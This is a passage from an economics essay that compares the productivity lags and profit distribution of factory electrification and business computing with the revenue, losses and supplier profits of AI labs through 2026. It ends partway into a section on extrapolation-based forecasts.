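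By 1910, the makers of electrical equipment would have looked like the best evidence that factories would soon become far more productive. Factory motor capacity had grown more than ninefold in ten years and would more than triple in the next ten. But output per hour grew slightly more slowly in both decades than it had in the 1890s. The large productivity gains came about ten years later than the equipment boom suggested.

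In 1920 the generating companies would have seemed more impressive. Devine's figures imply that the capacity of motors running on purchased electricity grew more than fivefold between 1909 and 1919, from about 1.7 million to 8.9 million horsepower, while the capacity of all factory motors grew about 3.4-fold. The difference came from manufacturers buying power instead of generating it, which had nothing to do with how useful the motors were. In the 1920s, growth slowed and motor capacity only a little more than doubled, while productivity surged. Motor capacity is an imperfect stand-in for revenue, but it suggests that growth in suppliers' sales would have misled an investor about the timing of the productivity gains. The productivity figures couldn't have corrected the mistake, because the economist John Kendrick didn't publish them until 1961.

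The results of early adopters were more informative. Damron followed 714 cotton mills and found that those that electrified raised labour productivity by 10% and total factor productivity by 9% relative to those that did not. Each mill is compared with its own past, so management that was already good can't explain the gain. David and Wright cite estimates that Japanese weaving factories with electric motors earned higher profit rates in 1910 and 1926 than those with steam or petroleum engines. This matches the earlier example in which only some firms have the $80 process and can still sell at the old price.

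The advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the technology too. In North Carolina, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. The profit gap between adopters and other firms can therefore show a technology's value while adoption is incomplete, even if the whole industry's profits never rise.

### Who gained

Utilities could collect only a small part of what electricity was worth to a factory. A factory with costs of $100,000 a year would have paid at most about $3,000 for power. If unit drive let it make 25% more with the same workers and machines, the extra output would have cost about $25,000 to make the old way. Even if half of that was for materials, which the factory still had to buy, the gain was $12,500, more than four times its power bill.

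Rate regulation weakened the link further. State commissions set the prices of the regional utilities, normally to cover costs and allow a fair return on capital. Under these rules a utility's earnings depend mainly on how much it has built, and much of the benefit of cheaper generation goes to customers as lower rates. Some utilities also gave services away to win customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free.

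Workers gained, but unequally. Damron found that, outside textiles, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than others and paid average wages about 16% higher, so the share of output that went to wages was about 4% lower. Among factories Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, these differences were smaller, and the fall in the wage share was no longer statistically significant. In the cotton mills, electrification raised top wages by about 4.5% for men and 3.5% for women, but did not raise the lowest wages.

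Real hourly wages in American industry rose much more than this, and after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright link the rise mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. Wages jumped by a similar amount in Britain, where productivity accelerated much less, so higher wages alone were not evidence of electricity's effect.

How much of the gains reached consumers seems to have depended on competition. Fiszbein and colleagues found that cheaper power increased output and jobs where firms were initially small, but raised productivity without increasing employment where firms were large. They suggest that large firms raised their profit margins instead of expanding. This evidence is indirect because it comes from data on output and employment, not prices or profits.

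Jovanovic and Rousseau found that new stock market listings surged between 1895 and 1929. But across 15 manufacturing sectors, those that had electrified most had only slightly more new listings, and the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Electrification explained about 3% of the differences between sectors. The surge in listings reflected a period of change but did not show where the technology was most useful.

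### Did electricity cause the surge of the 1920s?

Electrification probably can't explain the whole surge. The electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If each newly electrified factory became 10% more productive, as in Damron's cotton mills, average productivity would have risen by only about 2.5%. Even a gain of 30% per factory would have added less than 8%, while output per hour rose by 72%. The rest must have come from factories that already had motors and reorganised around unit drive, from gains that spread to other firms, or from causes unrelated to electricity.

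David and Wright accept that scarcer labour, high investment and the spread of Henry Ford's assembly methods also mattered, but they see electricity as the common factor. In support of their view, 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries accelerated at about the same time, as they would if one widely used technology were responsible. Damron cites estimates, including David's, that attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing total factor productivity to electrification.

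Other economists doubt the dating. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend in American labour productivity from business cycles. They found that the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924 and then levelled off at the higher rate, so part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. This would make the lag shorter than the ten-year figures suggest. They also found an acceleration in Britain and Japan as electricity spread, but not in Germany. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared five countries and found no general productivity boost from electric power.

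The size of the surge is also uncertain, because Devine relied on Kendrick's estimates, as did David and Wright. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer's *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019) rebuilt the figures for 38 industries across the whole economy and found slower productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 than Kendrick had. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017), also rejected the claim that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove that growth. Electrification could still have had a large effect on factories in the 1920s, but these findings make it a weaker precedent for a single technology transforming a whole economy.

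### How far the comparison with AI holds

Electricity had to reach a factory before it could be useful. Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, while factories in between had no such advantage. AI reaches users through phones, computers and internet connections they already have. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that access to cheap power explains most of the national lag, AI could raise productivity much sooner than electricity did.

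If reorganisation was the main cause of the delay, the comparison with AI is closer. A firm that adds a chatbot to its old procedures resembles a mill that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its shafts. Yet a translation bureau can usually change its file system and checking procedure more easily than a manufacturer could abandon a working factory. Language models can also do part of the reorganisation by writing some of the software that connects them to a firm's systems.

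AI is also changing faster than electricity did. The price of electricity fell by a little over 2% a year on average, while the OECD's index of language-model prices has roughly halved each year. Electric motors did the same job in 1925 as in 1905, but AI models keep gaining new abilities, so firms may have to reorganise more than once. A forty-year lag is therefore a poor default assumption for AI.

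The problem of self-generated power may also arise with AI. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that no utility had sold. Firms can run freely available AI models on their own computers, which adds nothing to the revenue of companies that sell access to models. If many firms switched from their own computers to a paid service, or back, AI companies' revenue would change even if total use and the models' abilities did not.

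## Business computers: productivity without extra profit

Factories had to wait for an electricity supply, but any large American firm could buy computers in the 1980s, and most had done so by 1987. Output per hour had nevertheless grown slowly since the early 1970s. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a mismatch now called the Solow paradox.

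Computers were still a small part of the capital stock, which is the first of the usual explanations for the paradox that Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, cite an estimate that computers made up less than 1% of the economy's inputs from 1980 to 1992. Computers added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth of 2.3%.

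### The revival after 1995

Productivity growth then rose sharply. The table uses figures for American business outside farming from *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007). Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment.

| Percentage points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From using more IT per hour worked | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
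| From productivity gains in making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| From everything else | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.74 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

By this count, IT accounts for the whole acceleration after 1995. Jorgenson and colleagues, who also include housing and households' durable goods, attribute almost 80% of it to IT. After 2000, IT contributed less, and most of the growth came from other sources.

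To estimate how much using IT adds to productivity growth, economists multiply IT's share of income by the growth of IT capital per hour worked. To estimate how much making IT adds, they multiply the total factor productivity growth of the IT-producing industries by those industries' size. Oliner and colleagues infer that growth from prices. If an industry's prices fall much faster than its input costs, they conclude that its technology has improved quickly. But prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. They cite an estimate that chip makers' margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so some of the apparent speed-up in technology came from lower margins. Chip technology did improve faster in those years, so anyone judging it by chip makers' margins would have wrongly concluded that progress was slowing.

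Official statistics were slow to show the revival. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8%. A year later it had raised the figure to 1.9%, and by 2007 to 2.7%. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, expected productivity growth of about 1.2% a year for the next decade. Four years later it expected 2.7%.

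Sales of IT equipment were no better a guide. According to Jorgenson and colleagues, investment in IT grew by 22.2% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by only 1.7% a year after that, while productivity growth kept rising. Oliner and colleagues found that the industries whose profits had fallen most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s, probably because they cut costs the most.

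Some of the productivity growth measured after 2000 may have happened earlier. Official output leaves out most of what firms invest in new procedures and skills, so it can understate productivity growth while firms are building them and overstate it later. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. When Oliner and colleagues counted this investment, productivity growth was 2.95% a year in 1995–2000 and 2.43% in 2000–06, which reverses the order in the table.

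### One set of firms, three questions

National figures can't show who kept the gains. In *The Three Faces of IT Value*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) asked separately whether computers had made firms more productive, made them more profitable, or benefited their customers. Earlier researchers had used different data for these questions, which made it hard to tell whether they disagreed, so Hitt and Brynjolfsson used the same data for all three. They matched an annual survey of computer equipment at 367 large firms from 1988 to 1992 with the firms' published accounts. Some firms were missing in some years, leaving 1,248 observations. The average firm had sales of $8.4 billion and computers worth $110 million.

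To measure productivity, they estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs:

V = A × C^0.0307 × K^0.228 × L^0.686.

V is value added, roughly what the firm's output is worth beyond the materials it buys. C is computer capital, K is other capital, L is labour, and A allows for differences between sectors and years. The exponent on C means that a firm with 1% more computer capital had about 0.03% more value added. Computers were worth 3.55% of a year's value added at the average firm, so an extra dollar of computers was associated with 0.0307 / 0.0355, or about 87 cents, of extra value added a year, with a margin of error from roughly 50 cents to $1.25. An extra dollar of other capital was associated with about 9 cents.

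Computers have to earn a high return because they lose value quickly. But even if owning them cost 34% of their value each year, the benefit was clearly greater than the cost.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson compared firms' profits with their computer capital, allowing for size, sector and year. Computers had no detectable link with return on assets (profit as a share of what a firm owns) or return on equity (profit as a share of what its shareholders have put in). Firms with twice as much computer capital had a total shareholder return (the rise in the share price plus dividends) about 1.1 percentage points lower, when the average was 11.8%. But when the researchers analysed each year separately, this link appeared only in 1990, and one significant result in 15 such tests is about what chance would produce.

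They estimated the benefit to customers from the demand for computers. The quality-adjusted price of computers was falling by about a sixth each year. A buyer gains from a lower price on the computers it would have bought anyway, and also on the extra ones that have become worth buying. The two gains together are the added area under the demand curve, which Hitt and Brynjolfsson approximated as

gain = ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₀ / p₁) × V,

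where s is computer capital as a share of value added, p is the price of computers, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the year. For 1990, the share rose from 2.47% to 2.91%, the logarithm was 0.18 and V was $848.5 billion, which gives $4.1 billion. By 1992 the yearly gain was $7.5 billion, because firms had many more computers. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* applied similar methods to the whole US economy and put the net value of IT spending in 1987 at $50–70 billion. It estimated that IT was worth about three times its cost to consumers.

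However, the buyers in these calculations are firms, so their gain becomes consumer surplus only if competition makes them pass it on to customers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson rely on economic theory for this step. The $4.1 billion measures the value of cheaper computers, but not who received it. The evidence that it went to customers is that it didn't appear in profits.

### How strong the missing profit is as evidence

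Computers can raise output without raising profits if every firm can buy them, just as the firms in the earlier example earned only the normal return once they all had the $80 process. Computers can also increase competition. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cite a study of banking, where technology such as cash machines created a great deal of value but also let in new competitors and pushed prices down, which destroyed profitable lines of business. Ren and Dewan, in *Industry-Level Analysis of Information Technology Return and Risk*, found that IT contributed more to output and less to return on assets in more competitive industries, as pass-through would lead us to expect.

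But the missing profit is weak evidence on its own. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated that if their productivity estimate was right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points to return on assets, which averaged 7.2%. The standard error of their profit estimate was 0.95 points, so they could not have detected a gain of that size. Their equations also explained only 6–22% of the differences in the three measures, because many other things affect profits. Firms might have kept much of the gain from computers without it showing up in this test.

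This is discouraging for forecasters whichever explanation is right. The last dollar spent on computers returned about 87 cents a year, but researchers with five years of accounts from 367 firms still couldn't detect an effect on profits.

The data had other weaknesses. Firms reported their own computer equipment, although about three quarters of those surveyed responded and a second survey gave similar figures. The survey counted machines from personal computers to supercomputers but left out peripherals. Success may also lead firms to buy more computers. Hitt and Brynjolfsson checked for this by using earlier years' figures to predict each firm's inputs. The estimated return rose to 131%, but they weren't sure the check was good enough.

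They repeated the study with 370 firms in a working paper, *Productivity without Profit?* (1996), and again found higher productivity and gains for consumers but no extra profit. *Productivity, business profitability, and consumer surplus*, the journal article of the same year, also treats productivity, profit and consumer gains as separate questions.

### Firms that reorganised

Later work examined why some firms gained much more from computers than others. *Beyond Computation*, by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes a medical products maker, given the name MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of goods. Its workers had learned never to stop a machine to change products, and they ran the new machines the same way. The company got the gains it wanted only when it started again at a new site with young, handpicked staff. Productivity then rose so much that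 managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Rivals could buy the same machines, but they would have had to work out the new practices themselves.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that over a single year, the productivity gains from IT roughly equalled its cost. Over longer periods the gains were two to eight times as large, perhaps because firms had time to reorganise. In a survey of about 400 firms, those that both invested heavily in IT and let individuals and teams make more decisions were 5% more productive than firms that did only one.

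Among the 1,000 largest American firms, a dollar of ordinary capital was associated with about $1 of stock market value, but a dollar of IT capital was associated with $5 to $20. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference reflects assets that don't appear in the accounts, such as new procedures, software and trained staff. A firm that spent $9 on reorganising for each dollar of computers, and gained $10 in market value, would earn only a normal return on its $10 investment. A firm earns extra profit when it reorganises more cheaply or better than its rivals and they can't quickly copy it.

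Some firms did have such an advantage. Dell took orders over the internet and built each computer only once it was ordered, which kept its production costs up to 10% below its rivals'. It could sell computers with a new Intel processor within seven days of the processor's release, while some competitors needed eight weeks or more. In a study of 179 large listed firms, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim found that firms that based decisions on data had output and productivity 5–6% higher than their other investments and use of IT would predict. These firms also tended to have a higher return on equity and market value. Profit was therefore linked to how firms used computers, not to how much they spent on them.

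Good management could explain part of this, since well-run firms may be quicker to buy computers and to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a study which found that factories that adopted advanced manufacturing technology were already more productive beforehand. Even so, as with electric motors, the gap between firms seems more informative than the industry average.

### The alchemist fallacy

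In the late 1990s, investors expected enormous profits from the "new economy" of computers, software, telecommunications and the internet. The value of shares in these companies rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, and then the market crashed. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blames the bubble on the mistake named in the title. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich at today's gold price, but gold will become cheap once other people learn the trick.

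The NBER's summary of Nordhaus's earlier paper gives an example in which the new economy makes up 5% of output and its productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. This adds about $75 billion of value a year at first. If companies keep 90% of it, their shares should rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise. Under Nordhaus's estimates of what innovators keep, the rise should have been only about $400 billion. Investors could therefore have been right about the technology and still have pushed share values up by fifteen times too much. The justified rise may be even smaller, because imitators entered these industries quickly and information is cheap to copy.

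The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer a different explanation, described in Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). They argue that greater uncertainty about a company's growth makes its shares more valuable. In the standard formula, a share that pays a dividend D growing at a rate g is worth D / (r − g), where r is the return that investors require. If D is $1, r is 10% and g is 4%, the share is worth $16.70. If growth is instead equally likely to be 1% or 7%, expected growth is the same, but the share is worth either $11.10 or $33.30. The average is $22.20, a third more. Prices can then fall as investors learn more, even if the technology is doing well. On this view, investors in 1999 were not necessarily mistaken, and high share prices partly reflected their uncertainty about growth.

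Nordhaus's explanation also has to account for the few internet companies that became hugely profitable. The Money Illusion's blog post *Was the 1999-2000 tech “bubble” a bubble?* argues that only some of the companies had to succeed for the prices of 2000 to make sense. It points out that Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google later dominated the stock market, and that people once mocked Amazon for making no profit year after year. Investors who expected internet companies to earn a fortune were right, but in 2000 they could buy shares in only two of these five, Apple and Amazon. Netflix and Google listed later, and Facebook didn't yet exist.

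These companies' profits seem to have followed their market position more than the progress of computing. Jorgenson and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of IT equipment fell by 8.6% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2005. Amazon lost money throughout the first period, when prices fell faster, and reported its first annual profit for 2003. Thousands of failed internet companies could buy the same servers, but they couldn't buy Amazon's customers and warehouses or, later, Google's advertisers and Facebook's users. These assets were complements in Teece's sense, and each company controlled its own.

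Technology did help them win those positions. Google attracted users because its search engine was better than the others, and none of these businesses could have existed without cheap computing.

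## Revenue and profit of the companies that supply AI

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI itself, so a better model should increase their revenue soon after its release. Amazon sold books and Google sold advertising, so their accounts reflected advances in computing only indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for frontier models. Research by You and Bye found that they are growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever has. Neither has earned a steady profit.

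### The record since 2023

OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022. The company began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its revenue then grew at an annualized rate of 13.8x until December 2023 and 3.2x from then until August 2025.

The table gives run rates in billions of dollars. The early figures come from press reports that Epoch AI collected, and most of the figures up to August 2026 come from You and Bye. Anthropic's figures for mid-2025 and spring 2026 come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its latest two come from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, which draws on the documents for the company's November share sale. Entries with an asterisk are You and Bye's total for both companies minus Anthropic's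 figure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Start of 2025 | 5.6* | 0.9 |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 |
| Start of 2026 | 21* | 9 |
| Spring 2026 | 25* | 30 |
| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 |
| End of September 2026 | almost 50 | 71 |
| End of October 2026 | – | 81 |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | – |

The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026.

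Earned revenue has also risen. Anthropic's was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier.

### Different ways of counting

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI's sales had not changed. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traced the higher figure to information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. That figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while the lower one used OpenAI's own method, which counts only its share of certain partner sales. At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate was therefore either 40% higher than OpenAI's or equal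 to it, depending on which OpenAI figure is used.

The choice of accounting method can also distort revenue growth. Suppose a firm that pays OpenAI $100 directly moves its account to a cloud platform that keeps $20. OpenAI's revenue falls to $80, although the firm uses the model as much as before. Under Anthropic's method, revenue would stay at $100.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month of subscription fees. An extra $400 million of usage in one 28-day window therefore adds $5.2 billion to the run rate. Anthropic cautions that holidays can affect the figure, and that it may include money from customers who later turn out to have broken its rules.

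The run rates nevertheless agree well with the accounts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion. In mid-August, the middle of that quarter, its run rate was between the $65 billion of late July and the $71 billion of late September. OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion annualizes to $40 billion, close to You and Bye's figure for August.

OpenAI is a private company, so the public learns its financial figures mostly through leaks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) says that the company declined to explain its run rate. When Epoch AI models such reports, it allows for the amount to be off by 30% in either direction and the date by about two weeks. Epoch AI's pages give OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2023 as both $1.6 billion and $2 billion. Errors of this size hardly matter when revenue triples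 in a year, but they can hide a 10% change over two months or create the appearance of one.

### Profit depends on spending on the next model

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter but fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including it makes the loss $13.5 billion.

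In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $2.5 billion by its own adjusted measure. Under standard accounting it made an operating loss of $0.6 billion, after an operating profit of $1.0 billion in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was a change in the value of financial instruments such as notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains a similar loss in the first half of the year. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the holders of these instruments, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. Net income was therefore a misleading signal, because it fell as a result of Anthropic's improved prospects.

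Even the operating result mixes the cost of serving today's customers with the cost of building future models. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing capacity, or compute, at $9.9 billion for the quarter, which covers both. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh he thought the leading labs use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and 60% for research and training. If that split holds for Anthropic, about $5.9 billion went to future models. Without that spending, the operating loss would have been a profit of more than $5 billion, and the models on sale would have been just as good.

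Patel's numbers are an outsider's estimates. In the same interview, Patel thought that OpenAI might start to turn a profit in the third quarter, but it lost $10.9 billion that quarter. Whatever the exact split, a lab that expects rapid progress has good reason to spend more on research, so its losses may grow just before its models improve.

### When coding agents became useful

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. You and Bye think coding agents, which write and test software over many steps with little supervision, reached a critical threshold at about that time. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% a month in the second half of 2025 and by almost 50% a month between January and April 2026. Anthropic can have taken little of this added revenue from OpenAI, because OpenAI's run rate also rose, by about $4 billion in the first quarter.

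Benchmarks showed no comparable leap. Carollo and colleagues, whose evidence runs to about June 2026, describe steady improvement in the models' capabilities and costs, with some measures accelerating. Steady progress can produce a jump in revenue if a tool becomes worth paying for only once it is reliable enough. A programmer may gain nothing from an agent that gets six jobs out of ten right, because finding and fixing the other four takes too long, but may hand over most of the day's work to an agent that gets nine right.

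ChatGPT shows the same pattern, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a niche product, but ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, more than ten times its earlier level. Growth slowed to threefold the next year.

It is harder to show that coding caused the surge of 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its launch in mid-2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. That increase of about $1.5 billion is less than a third of the $5 billion by which Anthropic's total run rate grew between January and February alone. Companies that make other coding tools also pay to use Claude, so coding contributed more than this, but we can't tell how much more from these figures.

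Anthropic's revenue figures suggest that its growth came more from existing customers using the models for more work than from new customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue was 12 times as high as a year before. If the two figures cover the same sales, about three quarters of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

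Within about two to five months, revenue therefore reflected a real change in what AI could do for its users, but it was a poor measure of the size of that change. Anthropic's revenue run rate tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which does not mean that capability tripled. Part of the increase was diffusion, as existing customers extended the agents to more of their staff.

### Two flat months at OpenAI

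OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat in the autumn of 2026. The company told investors that the figure for September was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the company's plan.

OpenAI kept making technical progress in those months. On October 6 it published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer steps than the classic method (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). On November 24 it settled how many steps the task requires in a standard model of computation (Andreas Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, 2026). It also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that Sol matched the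 overall score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

Competition explains much of the gap. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one told readers to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. Google's new Neon model was also gaining users. In the third quarter, by contrast, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic's growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slowdown to the poor reception of several Claude models and to the strength of Astra. In October Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's barely moved. A lab's revenue seems to depend heavily on how its models compare with its rivals' at the time, and AI as a whole can advance while any one lab falls behind.

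Lower prices probably played a part as well. A customer who moves from GPT-6 Astra to Sol can get similar work done for $15 instead of $100. If a tenth of OpenAI's revenue moved this way and those customers bought no extra work, its run rate would fall by 8.5%, or more than $4 billion. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of spending through the API, the channel by which other companies' software uses a model, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Because Sol is cheaper, GPT-6.2's share of use could be larger than its share of spending. If all of that 5.9% went on Sol and the rest went on models as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 did about 29% of the work.

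But price cuts alone can't explain OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for the company's strong third quarter, along with new models and a focus on agents. Customers responded to lower prices that quarter by buying much more, but they don't seem to have done so in the autumn. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed the flat revenue on customers who had not increased their spending.

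OpenAI also undercharged by accident. Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that a billing mistake had discounted GPT-6.2 for most users since its launch, so subscribers could do more before reaching their limits and having to buy extra credits. The company announced the fix on November 25, so the mistake affected only the last part of the two months.

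Some of OpenAI's achievements were not products it could sell. Few customers will pay more for a chatbot because of a theorem about Fourier transforms, even if the theorem shows that AI can do original mathematics. Patel argued that the labs were also holding back their best models, partly for safety reasons. Revenue reflects only the models customers can use, so it falls further behind capability the longer a lab waits to release its best model.

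A shortage of compute could also keep revenue flat by limiting how many customers a lab can serve. Patel believed the labs were already giving a growing share of their new capacity to research. A shortage probably mattered less for OpenAI, which was trying to find customers. It expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the software company Salesforce, and it reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a maker of coding tools. If more sales went through such partners, OpenAI's way of counting would also make its growth look slower than it was.

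The period may have been too short. GPT-6.2 had been on sale for 13 days when November ended, whereas Anthropic's fastest growth came two to five months after it released Opus 4.5. The reported figures, "almost" and "about" $50 billion, are also too rounded to rule out growth of several per cent.

Most of this evidence points to a lost lead and lower prices, and none of it suggests that AI progress had slowed. Adding the two labs' run rates together would have kept a forecaster from wrongly reading OpenAI's revenue as a slowdown. The total rose by about 8% in October, although the two companies count revenue differently.

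### Which suppliers earn the profit

The labs' suppliers earn much more than the labs. Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025. AWS made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion in the quarter to September 2025. These figures are a year older than those for the labs' losses, but the suppliers' sales have kept growing. Ehsan reports that AWS's revenue rose by 39% over the following year to $46.0 billion, and that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103%.

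Anthropic's accounts show how the gain reaches suppliers. The company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $2.0 billion for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion for compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Patel put the usual price of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and said that SpaceX, which had capacity ready, could charge $25–40 million. Anthropic could afford this because it earned up to $50 million in revenue from each megawatt. If its short-term compute cost twice the normal price, it paid an extra $2.5 billion, more than four times its operating loss. Similarly, the maker of the scarce chip in the earlier example of the $100 product took the whole gain, although that chip had not improved.

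Carollo and colleagues found that memory chip prices had risen with the construction of data centres. According to Patel, memory makers earned nothing extra from AI in 2023 but now gain far more from it than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors. TSMC's product is at least as hard to replace, but TSMC has raised its prices slowly while the memory makers raised theirs quickly. A supplier's profit therefore depends on how it sets prices as well as on how scarce its product is.

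Profits have also shifted between suppliers within a few years. Patel recalled that the labs once sold answers for less than the compute cost them, so chip makers and their suppliers kept most of the gain. By mid-2026 the labs were earning large margins on their answers and spending the money on research. Owners of finished data centres had begun to charge more because they knew how much the labs could pay. The scarce complement was changing, as Teece warned it can.

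Growth in cloud and chip sales also partly reflects AI labs' forecasts of their own future sales. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, or 13 times its current annual revenue, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers are mostly free to leave. Makers of electric motors had a similar sales boom before 1910, about a decade before factories became much more productive.

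The cloud companies' net profits are an even worse guide, because Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, own large stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its Anthropic stake. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings while Google Cloud's revenue doubled. Some of the money the two companies invest in Anthropic also comes back to them as payments for compute. Their operating profits exclude gains and losses on shares but include any profit they make on those payments.

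## Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown so fast that some forecasters extrapolate the trend. They estimate how much these companies would earn once AI could do most of the work people do on computers, then calculate when revenue would reach that level at its current growth rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a calculation of this kind in 2025 for remote work, meaning all the work that people could do from home. AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. Greenblatt valued remote work at about $20 trillion a year and guessed that AI companies would collect 10% of that, or $2 trillion. If revenue kept tripling, it would grow the required 100-fold in a little over four years, by late 2029.

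If R is current revenue, g the factor by which it grows each year, V the value of the work and s the share of that value that AI companies collect, the wait in years is

t = ln(sV / R) / ln g.

With Greenblatt's numbers this is ln(100) / ln(3), or 4.2 years.

### How much the kept share matters

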